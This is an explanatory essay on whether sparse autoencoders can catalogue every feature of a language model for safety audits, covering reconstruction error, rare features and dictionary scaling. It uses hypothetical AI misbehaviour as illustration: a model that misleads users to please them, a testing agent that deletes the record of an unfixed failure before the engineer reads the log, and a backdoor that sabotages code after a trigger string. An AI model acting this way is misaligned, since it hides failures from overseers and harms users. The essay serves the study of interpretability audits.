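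Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2024 that people confuse two versions of this assumption, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) adopt his distinction in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The weak version is that networks represent some of their features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all of them that way. Someone who finds a single feature while debugging a model needs only the weak version, which has plenty of evidence. Enumerative safety needs something close to the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to that. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, and Llama 3 8B places numbers on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a demanding form of the strong version, in which the directions are also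 universal and cleanly separated, is "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

A list could still account for the circle of seven days with an entry for the whole plane in which they lie, as long as researchers know to look for a plane. But they can easily look for the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers had tried first.

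Smith has a deeper doubt, because he thinks a system can do something consistently without any part of it representing that thing. His examples include AlphaZero, a program that chooses chess moves by searching through possible continuations. When the search determines the choice, the reason for it may not be represented anywhere in the program. Similarly, many animals act as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they do so through many separate habits.

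A language model could mislead people in the same way. Suppose training rewards replies that users like, and the model learns to leave bad news out of summaries, round estimates in the user's favour, and give in when a user repeats a false claim. Its users would then hold many false beliefs, all more pleasant than the truth. A complete list of the model's features could still have no entry for misleading users.

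Smith also questions whether every direction has a meaning that a person can state in isolation. A model might count how many times it has repeated some internal step. The count would matter to the computation but correspond to nothing in the text, so an auditor who labels latents by reading text samples could easily mislabel it. Smith uses the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the strong version combined with the assumption that every direction has such a meaning. If this hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. His doubts count against guarantees that depend on having catalogued everything, but he does not think they undermine the use of SAEs for finding examples of worrying behaviour.

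### Features of the model and features of the data

Even if the strong feature hypothesis were true, researchers would still have to find the directions the model uses. An ordinary SAE learns only from the activations of one layer. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such methods are likely to find features of the activations, which capture statistical patterns in the data as it passes through a layer. These may differ from the features of the model, which are the ones its later layers use.

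In one of their examples, a layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model uses the features blue, red, square and circle, and each object activates two of them. An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by giving each object its own latent, because then only one latent is active at a time. The reconstruction is perfect and the four labels are accurate, but the model does not use these four features.

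In another example, a layer uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads only the direction in their activations that gives $x^2$. The activations also vary along other directions, as by-products, and the useful direction can't be identified from the activations alone. An SAE would probably find several directions but miss the useful one. In a large model, thousands of such calculations would overlap in the same layer, and the by-products might still look meaningful, because each would be active on text related to its calculation.

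Such a list can be defended as a translation only for combinations that the SAE has seen. If an auditor knows how red squares and red circles each affect the later layers, they also know how red affects them, because those two latents cover everything red. But suppose the SAE's training data contained no red circles. The SAE would learn latents for the other three objects and reconstruct all of its data perfectly, and the list would have no entry for a red circle. The model would still respond to a red circle, because it processes colour and shape separately. An auditor making a claim about every input has to cover that case.

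To remedy these problems, the Apollo researchers propose training dictionaries on several layers at once, so that the dictionaries favour directions that later layers use, or decomposing the weights, which contain everything the model does. Transcoders already use some of this extra information, but the researchers doubted that the basic version of any public technique could handle all of their examples. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of them agreed that the argument was not a knockdown one and pointed to the word "may" in the title. Their examples show how a list of features can go wrong, but finding out how often this happens would require experiments on real models.

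### Three harmless features and a deleted record

Even if the list were complete, contained the model's own features, and labelled every one accurately, the model could still combine harmless features into a harmful action. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, raises this as a general problem for enumerative safety, arguing that high-level behaviours often drive risk more than individual features do. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) makes the related point that a property such as safety may be spread across many SAE latents.

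Consider an invented example. A company uses an AI agent to test its software overnight. The agent keeps a log, which an engineer reads in the morning. Three of the model's features matter here. Feature A is active when a log entry records a failure, feature B when a person is going to review the document, and feature C when the agent is tidying a file by removing lines. Every pair of them leads to something useful:

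| Active features | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A and B | Moves the failure to the top of the report |
| A and C | Removes an error message after fixing the bug |
| B and C | Removes duplicate lines before the review |
| A, B and C | Deletes the record of an unfixed failure before the engineer reads the log |

A single neuron in a later layer could produce the last row. If each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, the neuron could compute $\text{ReLU}(A + B + C - 2)$. This is 0 when only two features are active, but when all three are active it is 1 and the agent deletes the record.

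An auditor who reads only the list sees "failure recorded", "document for review" and "tidying a file", and reasonably approves all three, since a good testing agent needs them. The auditor probably also finds a deception feature elsewhere in the list. If they apply the test that Elhage and colleagues suggest, and check whether the deception feature takes part in the circuit that deletes log entries, they find that it doesn't and conclude that the agent does not hide its failures. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because if each of the three features were active on one step in a thousand, independently of the others, all three would coincide on only one step in a billion.

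Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far a model's behaviour departs from a sum of separate effects. They remove different subsets of the active latents and record the model's behaviour each time. They then find the best prediction of that behaviour from the individual effects of the latents, and the best prediction that also uses the effects of pairs. The residual of a prediction is the share of the variance in behaviour that it misses.

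In the log example, the three features have eight subsets, and the agent deletes the record for only one of them. If all eight are equally likely, the variance of the behaviour is $\tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{7}{8} = \tfrac{7}{64}$. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, individual effects account for 3/64, pairs for another 3/64, and the three-way interaction for the remaining 1/64. So a prediction from individual effects leaves 4/7 of the variance (57%) unexplained, and one that includes pairs still leaves 1/7 (14%).

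Ma and colleagues measured residuals in real models, and many were much smaller. They took the 16 most active latents on each prompt, for six simple behaviours in each of three models. Predictions from the latents' individual effects put new subsets in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and including pairs raised it to 0.996. The effects nearly add up in these simple tasks, which is encouraging for understanding a model one feature at a time.

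The effects added up much less well when the team steered Llama 3.1 8B with combinations of 16 directions and measured its response to 1,400 exam questions. Predictions from individual effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%, though some of the remainder may be error from fitting to a limited sample. Neither experiment tested for harmful behaviour, and samples of this size would almost never contain a combination as rare as the one in the log example.

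### Reading circuits, and looking only for deliberate harm

One reply is that auditors should read the circuits as well as the features, as Elhage and colleagues intended. An auditor who traced the deletion back through its inputs would find the neuron and see from its weights that three features together switch it on. This works for any harm the auditor thinks to trace. To catch other harms, the auditor would have to judge combinations of features without knowing which action to worry about, and 34 million latents form more than $10^{21}$ sets of three.

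In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critic of the field doubts that even analysing every circuit would be enough to deal with deception. One possible reason, from the log example, is that the auditor also has to know how the company uses the log, because deleting a duplicate entry is fine but deleting one the engineer needs is harmful.

Another reply is to restrict the claim to deliberate failures, as Olah suggested. In the log example, the agent doesn't represent the engineer as someone to mislead, so its action arguably isn't deliberate deception, and the auditor was right to find none. Deliberate deception plausibly requires a model to represent both what is true and what it is trying to make the user believe. An auditor could look up those particular features in the list and follow them through the circuits, which is much less work than judging every combination.

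The restricted claim does not help the engineer, who still loses the record. It also depends on the assumption that a model cannot deceive deliberately without representing the deception explicitly, an assumption of the kind Smith doubts. If a model could produce a deception the way AlphaZero produces a move, through a long process in which no single part represents the aim, an auditor could track every deception feature on the list and still miss it.

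## How much of a model's internal activity do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained?

Enumerative safety needs a complete list of features, and the lists researchers have come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's reconstruction never matches the real activations exactly, and the difference is an error vector for each token. Published figures for the size of this error range from 0.04% to about a third of the variance in the activations, and the smallest figure is the most misleading.

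### Two yardsticks

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 when an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly and 1 when it does no better than always guessing the average activation. FVU counts all variance equally, whether or not the model uses it.

The second measure is how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. This loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token.

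The rise in loss from replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction is often compared with the rise from setting those activations to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scored an SAE with 16 million latents this way. They had trained it at OpenAI on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They thought this figure too flattering, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is normally 2 and that zeroing raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then means that the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.18, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by about a sixth on average.

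Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss. For the 16-million-latent SAE, this was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, which describes the same increase in loss as the 98.2% figure. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), also compares the result to a model trained with roughly ten times less compute.

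### Does the error keep shrinking?

To find out how the error changes with the size of the dictionary, Gao and colleagues trained many SAEs on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Their SAEs use a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researchers could choose the number of active latents exactly. With $n$ latents in the dictionary, the curve that best fitted the FVU was

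$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term is a power law that shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so growing the dictionary can't reduce it. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.34 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, of which the second term contributes 0.18. For a billion latents, far more than in any SAE trained for the paper, the formula gives 0.20.

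A constant in a fitted curve is weaker evidence of a floor than a direct measurement would be. Gao and colleagues included the constant because it substantially improved the fit, and they write that they did not initially see why there should be one. They suggested that some of the activations might be unstructured noise, which an SAE would learn extremely slowly. The height of the floor is also uncertain, since a separate fit of the error against training compute gave a constant of 0.09.

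Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet that left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Their training loss fell roughly as a power law as they used more compute, but that loss includes the sparsity penalty as well as the error, so it doesn't show whether the error alone levels off. Their largest dictionary was also effectively smaller than its nominal 34 million latents, because about 65% of them never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

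### Newer and much better-looking figures

Some more recent figures, such as the 21.7% for the Haiku transcoder, are similar to those from 2024. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports an FVU of about 0.11 at one layer and 0.15 to 0.16 at the next, with little difference across eight training runs.

Other SAEs appear to leave almost nothing unexplained. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten open models. Their SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.96% in Qwen 2.5 7B, although each dictionary had only four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions.

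Their paper explains why such scores mean little. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take extremely large values on a few tokens, often the first. Earlier research had found that these massive activations can be mostly independent of the text and that they draw attention to the tokens that carry them. They stretch the cloud of activation vectors so far in one direction that, in the models Delisle and Tan tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along it. Statisticians call the direction of greatest variance the first principal component, or PC1. If $w_1$ is the share of the variance along PC1, then

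$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where $\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ measures the error on everything outside PC1. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes, and the reported score is the content error multiplied by the small number $1 - w_1$.

In Qwen, about 99.89% of the variance lies along the first principal component (PC1) and 0.11% lies elsewhere. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves about 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, which is 33% of the variance outside PC1. In GPT-2, the SAE leaves 0.4% of the total unexplained, which is about 14% of the variance outside PC1. Across the models, SAEs with 64 active latents left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

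Delisle and Tan then removed PC1 from the activations before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the content error by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of the error was not a side effect of the massive activations. These SAEs were small and trained on 5 million tokens, and larger ones would probably do better. The problem also affects Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for Google's open models, where the FVU outside PC1 is about 2.1 times the total FVU. Some other public dictionaries rescale the activations in a way that greatly reduces the effect.

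### Splitting the error into parts

These scores measure the size of the error but don't show what it contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vectors in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They use "dark matter" to mean the unexplained variance, whereas Olah had used it for rare features missing from the dictionary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that researchers have reported several quantities under this name and that the numbers are not interchangeable.

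Engels and colleagues used 329 public SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and discarded the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

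They first tested whether a weighted sum of the activations (a linear probe) could predict how large the SAE's error would be on a given token. According to their summary, the best probe explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, though their layer-by-layer results show lower values at the first few and last few layers.

This would be expected if the error consisted of features that the SAE had not learned. Suppose that two such features point in perpendicular directions and have strengths 3 and 4 when active. When both are active, the squared length of the error is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. A probe made of 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second gives $3 \times 3 + 4 \times 4 = 25$ on the same token. When only the first feature is active, both numbers are 9. So a linear probe can predict the squared length of a sum of features like these, as long as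 the features barely overlap and have fairly steady strengths.

In a second, harder test, Engels and colleagues looked for a matrix $\mathbf{b}$ that predicts the whole error vector, including its direction, from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. The best matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share fell as the dictionary grew and as the SAE used more active latents. The matrix does more than correct for SAE reconstructions being systematically too short (about 10% too short in Gemma Scope). If it did only that, its predictions would point in the same direction as $\mathbf{x}$, but their cosine similarity with $\mathbf{x}$ was only about 0.5.

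They call the part of the error that the matrix predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. As a share of the total variance, the nonlinear error is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\ \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{b}\mathbf{x}\big)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $\mathbf{x}$ that the sum explains. At the middle layers of both Gemma models, this number stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. At other layers it fell somewhat, though Gemma Scope has too few SAEs there to be sure.

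Engels and colleagues also fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error, as Gao and colleagues had done. The constant was higher than the nonlinear error. If both trends continue, the total error has three parts. One comes from absent features, which a larger dictionary would pick up. The other two, some linear error and the nonlinear error, remain at any dictionary size.

Here is how the split works with invented numbers for a layer whose total variance is 100:

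| Part of the variance | Small SAE | Larger SAE | Limit of endless growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the SAE | 75 | 78 | 82 |
| Absent features | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Remaining linear error | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nonlinear error | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The small SAE has an error of 25 units, of which the matrix predicts 12 and the other 13 are nonlinear error. The total error curve levels off at 18, so a researcher concludes that 7 of the 25 units come from absent features and that the other 5 predictable units will remain. For the larger SAE, the matrix predicts 9 of 22 units, so the predictable share falls from 48% to 41%. This share also falls with size in the real data.

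Researchers measure how much of the error is linear and how much is nonlinear, but they estimate how much of the linear error comes from absent features by extrapolating a curve, so a slightly different fit would change that estimate.

The researchers also compared a small and a large SAE and found that both had large errors on mostly the same tokens. Even when the average FVU is 25%, the error on some tokens can therefore be much larger, and a bigger dictionary will usually reduce it less than an auditor would hope.

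### Where the nonlinear error comes from

Engels and colleagues try to explain the error by assuming that each activation vector is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which might be noise or structure that a few directions cannot capture. Under this assumption, an SAE's error comes from the features it hasn't learned, the dense component, and the mistakes it adds by learning common features with slightly wrong directions and strengths. They suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of these added mistakes.

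This matters for safety because, if they are right, much of the apparent floor on unexplained activity comes from the SAE and doesn't correspond to anything in the model. They tested the idea on artificial activations made from an SAE's output, so they knew which features were present. They added noise either to the activations, to imitate a dense component, or to the reconstruction, to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their method distinguished the two kinds of noise well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 between the added noise and their estimate of it. When they repeated the test with sums of random vectors, the method failed even without added noise. Other researchers have found that random vectors imitate real activations badly, so this failure may not carry over to real activations, but it shows that the method depends on the activations having the right structure.

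They also checked whether the two kinds of error differ in ways that the definition doesn't guarantee. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activations, which suggests that this error contains fewer unlearned features. They then trained a new SAE on each kind of error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, against 0.54 for linear error. A language model then described the new latents and used its descriptions to predict when they would activate. It did about 5 percentage points worse on latents from the nonlinear error. These gaps are all in the expected direction but modest. The new SAE still explained about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that error is far from pure noise.

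Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error, and neither removed much of it. In the first, they kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the SAE's quick estimate of which latents to use with a slower search called gradient pursuit. This lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents explains very little of it. Predicting the error from SAEs on earlier parts of the model worked better, accounting for 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total.

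*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B using only clinical text. Their error was smaller than that of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This fits the three-part picture, since a dictionary that needs to cover only medicine will miss fewer of its features. These SAEs would help someone who wants to understand a medical assistant, but not someone who has to make a claim about every input.

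Nobody has yet explained the constant. The 2026 survey considers two popular explanations and finds neither sufficient. A feature that lies along a curve needs more latents for a finer approximation, but this alone doesn't prove that the error levels off above zero. A feature can also be spread across several layers, but that doesn't force an error at any one layer.

### What the error does in the model

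Even if the SAE creates part of the error, the rest might contain something that the model uses. Early evidence seemed alarming. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss more than a random change of the same size did. Later work found that this gap disappears with a fairer comparison, a change in the direction of the difference between two real activation vectors. Models are evidently more sensitive to realistic changes than to random ones, and SAE errors affect them about as much as other realistic changes do.

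Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the sparse autoencoder's error back to its reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. Later layers therefore use the nonlinear error, which is the harder of the two to interpret.

Other researchers traced the role of the errors in a single task. They gave Gemma 2 2B phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". At the last token, they replaced the SAE errors in all but the final two layers with their dataset averages and kept the latents in place. Faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right verb that survives, fell to 0.13. Restoring as few as three of the most important latents from layers 16 to 21 to their proper values brought faithfulness back completely. Restoring only the layer 18 latent for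 plural subjects, which they had first guessed the errors were helping to build, had no effect.

This suggests that the errors at earlier layers carried information that the model later used to build latents people can interpret. It doesn't show that the information passed only through the errors, and the researchers could not say what form it took. Subject–verb agreement is among the most common patterns in English, so rarity is very unlikely to be why the dictionaries missed this information.

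### Explained variance that nobody understands

Sparse autoencoders capture some activity that doesn't suit a sparse dictionary, using latents that are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents are hard to label, and one could suspect that they are by-products of training.

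To test this suspicion, the team removed the directions covered by one Gemma 2 2B SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When the team instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense ones appeared as before. The dense latents must therefore reflect something in the model's activations. Most of the densest ones also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activity can't be negative, so the SAE uses one latent for each direction along a line.

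Sun and colleagues identified the roles of several kinds of dense latent. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. In the last layers, others promote all tokens that begin with a certain letter. A third kind covers directions that make up a substantial part of the activation vector's length but have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these made the model's predictions more confident. They seem to control its confidence through the step that rescales the activations.

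Another kind of latent is harder to catalogue because its meaning seems to change with the text. In one passage, a pair of these latents separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The team amplified one latent or the other while the model wrote a continuation, then used a second language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The result was inconclusive in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53–80% when they came from other passages. The researchers do not rule out that these latents have some general meaning that is hard to put into words. But if the meaning does depend on context, no single label would be right, even though the SAE explains their variance.

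A low FVU is even weaker evidence that the SAE has found the model's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reach an FVU of zero using one latent at a time, by having a separate latent for every possible vector. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model's features. Ordinary SAEs have a milder version of this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovers much of the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million, but that finding the same features reliably across repeated training runs takes larger amounts of data.

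### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

Variance measures how much activations differ between tokens, but the danger from a component depends on what later layers do with it, and a very small component can decide an action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent's choice between reporting a problem and skipping the report depends on a single direction in an activation vector of length 100. Along that direction, the SAE's reconstruction contributes 0.3 towards reporting, and the error contains a component of length 0.5 towards skipping. The agent skips the report. Someone using only the reconstruction would wrongly predict that it will report, even though the missing component is only 0.0025% of the vector's squared length.

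The mismatch can be extreme in a real model. In Qwen, a dictionary that reconstructed only PC1 would explain about 99.89% of the variance but miss everything else the model represents at that layer. DeepMind's probes for harmful requests provide more direct evidence that reconstructions can lose safety-relevant information, since they did worse on unfamiliar data when given SAE reconstructions.

A large unexplained component may also be harmless. If an SAE failed to capture the first principal component (PC1), its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would be very high, but the missing component carries little information about the text. Massive activations are unlikely to contain a hidden plan, although removing the weights that produce them can badly damage the model. If Engels and colleagues are right about the nonlinear error, part of the error variance comes from the SAE rather than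 the model. An auditor who demanded an FVU close to zero might spend most of their effort on noise and the SAE's own mistakes.

Prediction loss avoids some of these problems, because omitting a component that later layers don't use doesn't raise it. But it is an average over ordinary text, so losing a rare mechanism hardly changes it. The compute comparison makes the damage to GPT-4 look much worse than the 98.2% figure does, but it has the same limitation. An auditor can't tell from either measure how likely it is that a dangerous mechanism lies in the part that the SAE misses.

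## Can larger dictionaries find the rare features that are missing?

A larger dictionary is the obvious remedy for missing rare features. In a July 2024 essay, Chris Olah roughly estimated how much larger it would have to be. The essay appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes that the team asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. He called the missing features the "dark matter" of neural networks. A few months later, Engels and colleagues used the same name for unexplained variance.

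### Coffee shops in San Francisco

Olah counted about 13 million latents in use in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of them responded to particular San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If the model has a feature for each of them, the dictionary lacks at least a hundred features for every neighbourhood, each correspondingly rarer in text. Multiplying the 13 million latents by a hundred gives 1.3 billion features, and Olah thought the true number was probably higher.

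Chris Olah saw other signs that dictionaries miss rare features. Claude knew who he was, but the dictionary was far from having a "Chris Olah" latent. Models may also store memorised passages as separate features, which could be numerous and extremely rare. Most of a model's features might then be too rare to find. Olah added that such features matter less because they are rare, but a mechanism that does serious harm matters even if it acts only once a year.

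The weak step in this argument is inferring which features a model has from what it knows. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can pick out a concept by combining features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A model could represent a coffee shop in the same way, by combining features for its street, its type and a detail or two. Olah's hundredfold estimate would then be too high. This would not make an auditor's work much easier, because the auditor would have to interpret combinations of latents.

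### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues had found a similar gap for London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Scaling Monosemanticity investigated what determines whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, the researchers gave Claude a short prompt ending in the concept's name, noted the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude describe each latent from the text that activates it. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. A latent for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count as a Feynman latent, but one for "mid-20th century physicists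 such as Richard Feynman" would not.

A concept's frequency in text predicted well whether a dictionary included it, and the rough threshold was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of being included when it appeared slightly less often than once every $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of latents in use. The thresholds below are calculated from this rule and the share of latents that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

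| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never activated | Latents in use | Rarest concepts with an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1 million | Slightly rarer than 1 token in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | Slightly rarer than 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | Slightly rarer than 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but the concepts it reaches are only about 11 times as rare. Templeton and colleagues extrapolated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion latents in use.

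The researchers could not tell whether the frequency rule reflects Claude's training data or the SAEs'. The two datasets were similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If Claude represents rare concepts only faintly, more SAE training may not help, but if the SAEs saw too few examples of them, better data should.

### A feature that fires once in 10 billion tokens

A feature that is active on one token in 10 billion would appear about 1,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training text, which may be enough for a model to learn it. An SAE usually trains on much less text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) used general-purpose SAEs that had trained on 2 billion tokens. A training set of that size would contain the feature 0.2 times on average and would have an 82% chance of not containing it at all. The 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used for its GPT-4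 SAE would contain it about four times.

By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary would need around 10 billion latents in use to include this feature, about 830 times as many as their largest dictionary had. They also reasoned that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. If 1,000 examples were enough (an invented figure), the SAE would need 10 trillion tokens, as many as the model itself was trained on.

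The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so increasing both by a factor of 830 takes about 700,000 times as much compute. The dictionary would also be hard to store. Each latent has an encoding weight and a decoding weight for every dimension of the layer, so the dictionary for a layer with 4,000 dimensions would need 80 trillion weights. It would cover only that layer, and it would not remove the part of the reconstruction error that seems to remain at any dictionary size.

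Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. With their methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did. They suggested reducing the compute that SAEs need, perhaps by using only a section of the dictionary for each token, or making SAEs learn from fewer examples. Olah considered it a critical open question whether the method can become orders of magnitude more efficient.

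### Triggers that the training text does not contain

A more efficient method would still learn only from activations that occur in its training data. The consequence is easiest to see in a simplified model of SAE training by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that features do not overlap. The average training loss is then

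$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ is the number of latents that represent it, $L_i$ is the loss on that feature when it is active, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. For a feature that is either present or absent, $L_i$ is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one, where $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty. Adding a latent for the feature therefore lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. The dictionary of $N$ latents with the lowest loss covers the $N$ most common features, and a larger one adds the next most common.

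A feature that is active on one token in 10 billion lowers the loss by less than $10^{-10}$, but the gain is still positive. If a feature is never active on the training text, $p_i$ is zero and so is the gain, however large the dictionary is. Suppose a model contains a mechanism that sabotages the user's code, but only after a certain string appears. On text without the string, the model's activations are the same as they would be if the mechanism did not exist. Training an SAE on those activations therefore can't reveal whether the mechanism exists, however large the SAE is or however long it trains.

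More text helps only if some of it contains the trigger. Someone planting a trigger can choose ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows about $10^{47}$ strings. Nobody will collect enough ordinary text to include the right one. A mechanism that also responds weakly to strings similar to its trigger would leave some trace, as the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The mechanism is in the weights whether or not the text contains the trigger, so methods that work from the weights do not have this limitation.

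A dictionary's training text can lack a trigger by accident. The training text for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so a mechanism that depended on that format would never have activated during training.

Templeton and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. They trained their SAE only on text, but its latents also responded to images of the same things. One latent for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to vulnerable code. The researchers therefore hoped that an SAE trained on abstract discussion of a danger would also respond to concrete instances of it, though they called these observations very preliminary.

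This could help someone who monitors the model while it runs. When the trigger arrives and the model starts writing sabotaged code, the vulnerability latent may become active and raise an alarm. It helps an auditor much less before deployment, because we should expect any capable model to have a vulnerability latent, as well as a deception latent, and the list would have no latent for the string that triggers the sabotage.

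### Do networks really store special cases?

Missing rare special cases would matter less if a network had no room for them. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, using the same kind of tiny network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. The earlier networks had unlimited training data, but these were trained on a limited number of examples.

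Networks trained on few examples stored the individual examples in superposition, while those trained on many stored the features that the examples were made of. For training set sizes in between, performance on new data got worse before it got better, a pattern known as double descent.

Individual examples suit superposition because they never occur together and so can't interfere with each other. The pentagon from the earlier experiments can therefore become a polygon with many more corners. If a network places twenty examples at equal distances around a circle, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.95. Adding an offset of −0.95 and applying ReLU leaves only the correct reading, at 0.05, which the network can scale up by a factor of 20. Two dimensions can hold as many mutually exclusive examples as the network's precision allows.

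Adam Jermyn, also at Anthropic, extended the experiment by repeating some training examples many times. The resulting network had general features and a hard-coded response to the repeated example. This is a small version of the case that worries auditors, a model that works normally except on one input. A later post, *More findings on memorization and double descent*, replicated some of the original results, partly in the hope that understanding memorisation would make backdoors (hidden mechanisms activated by a trigger) easier to detect.

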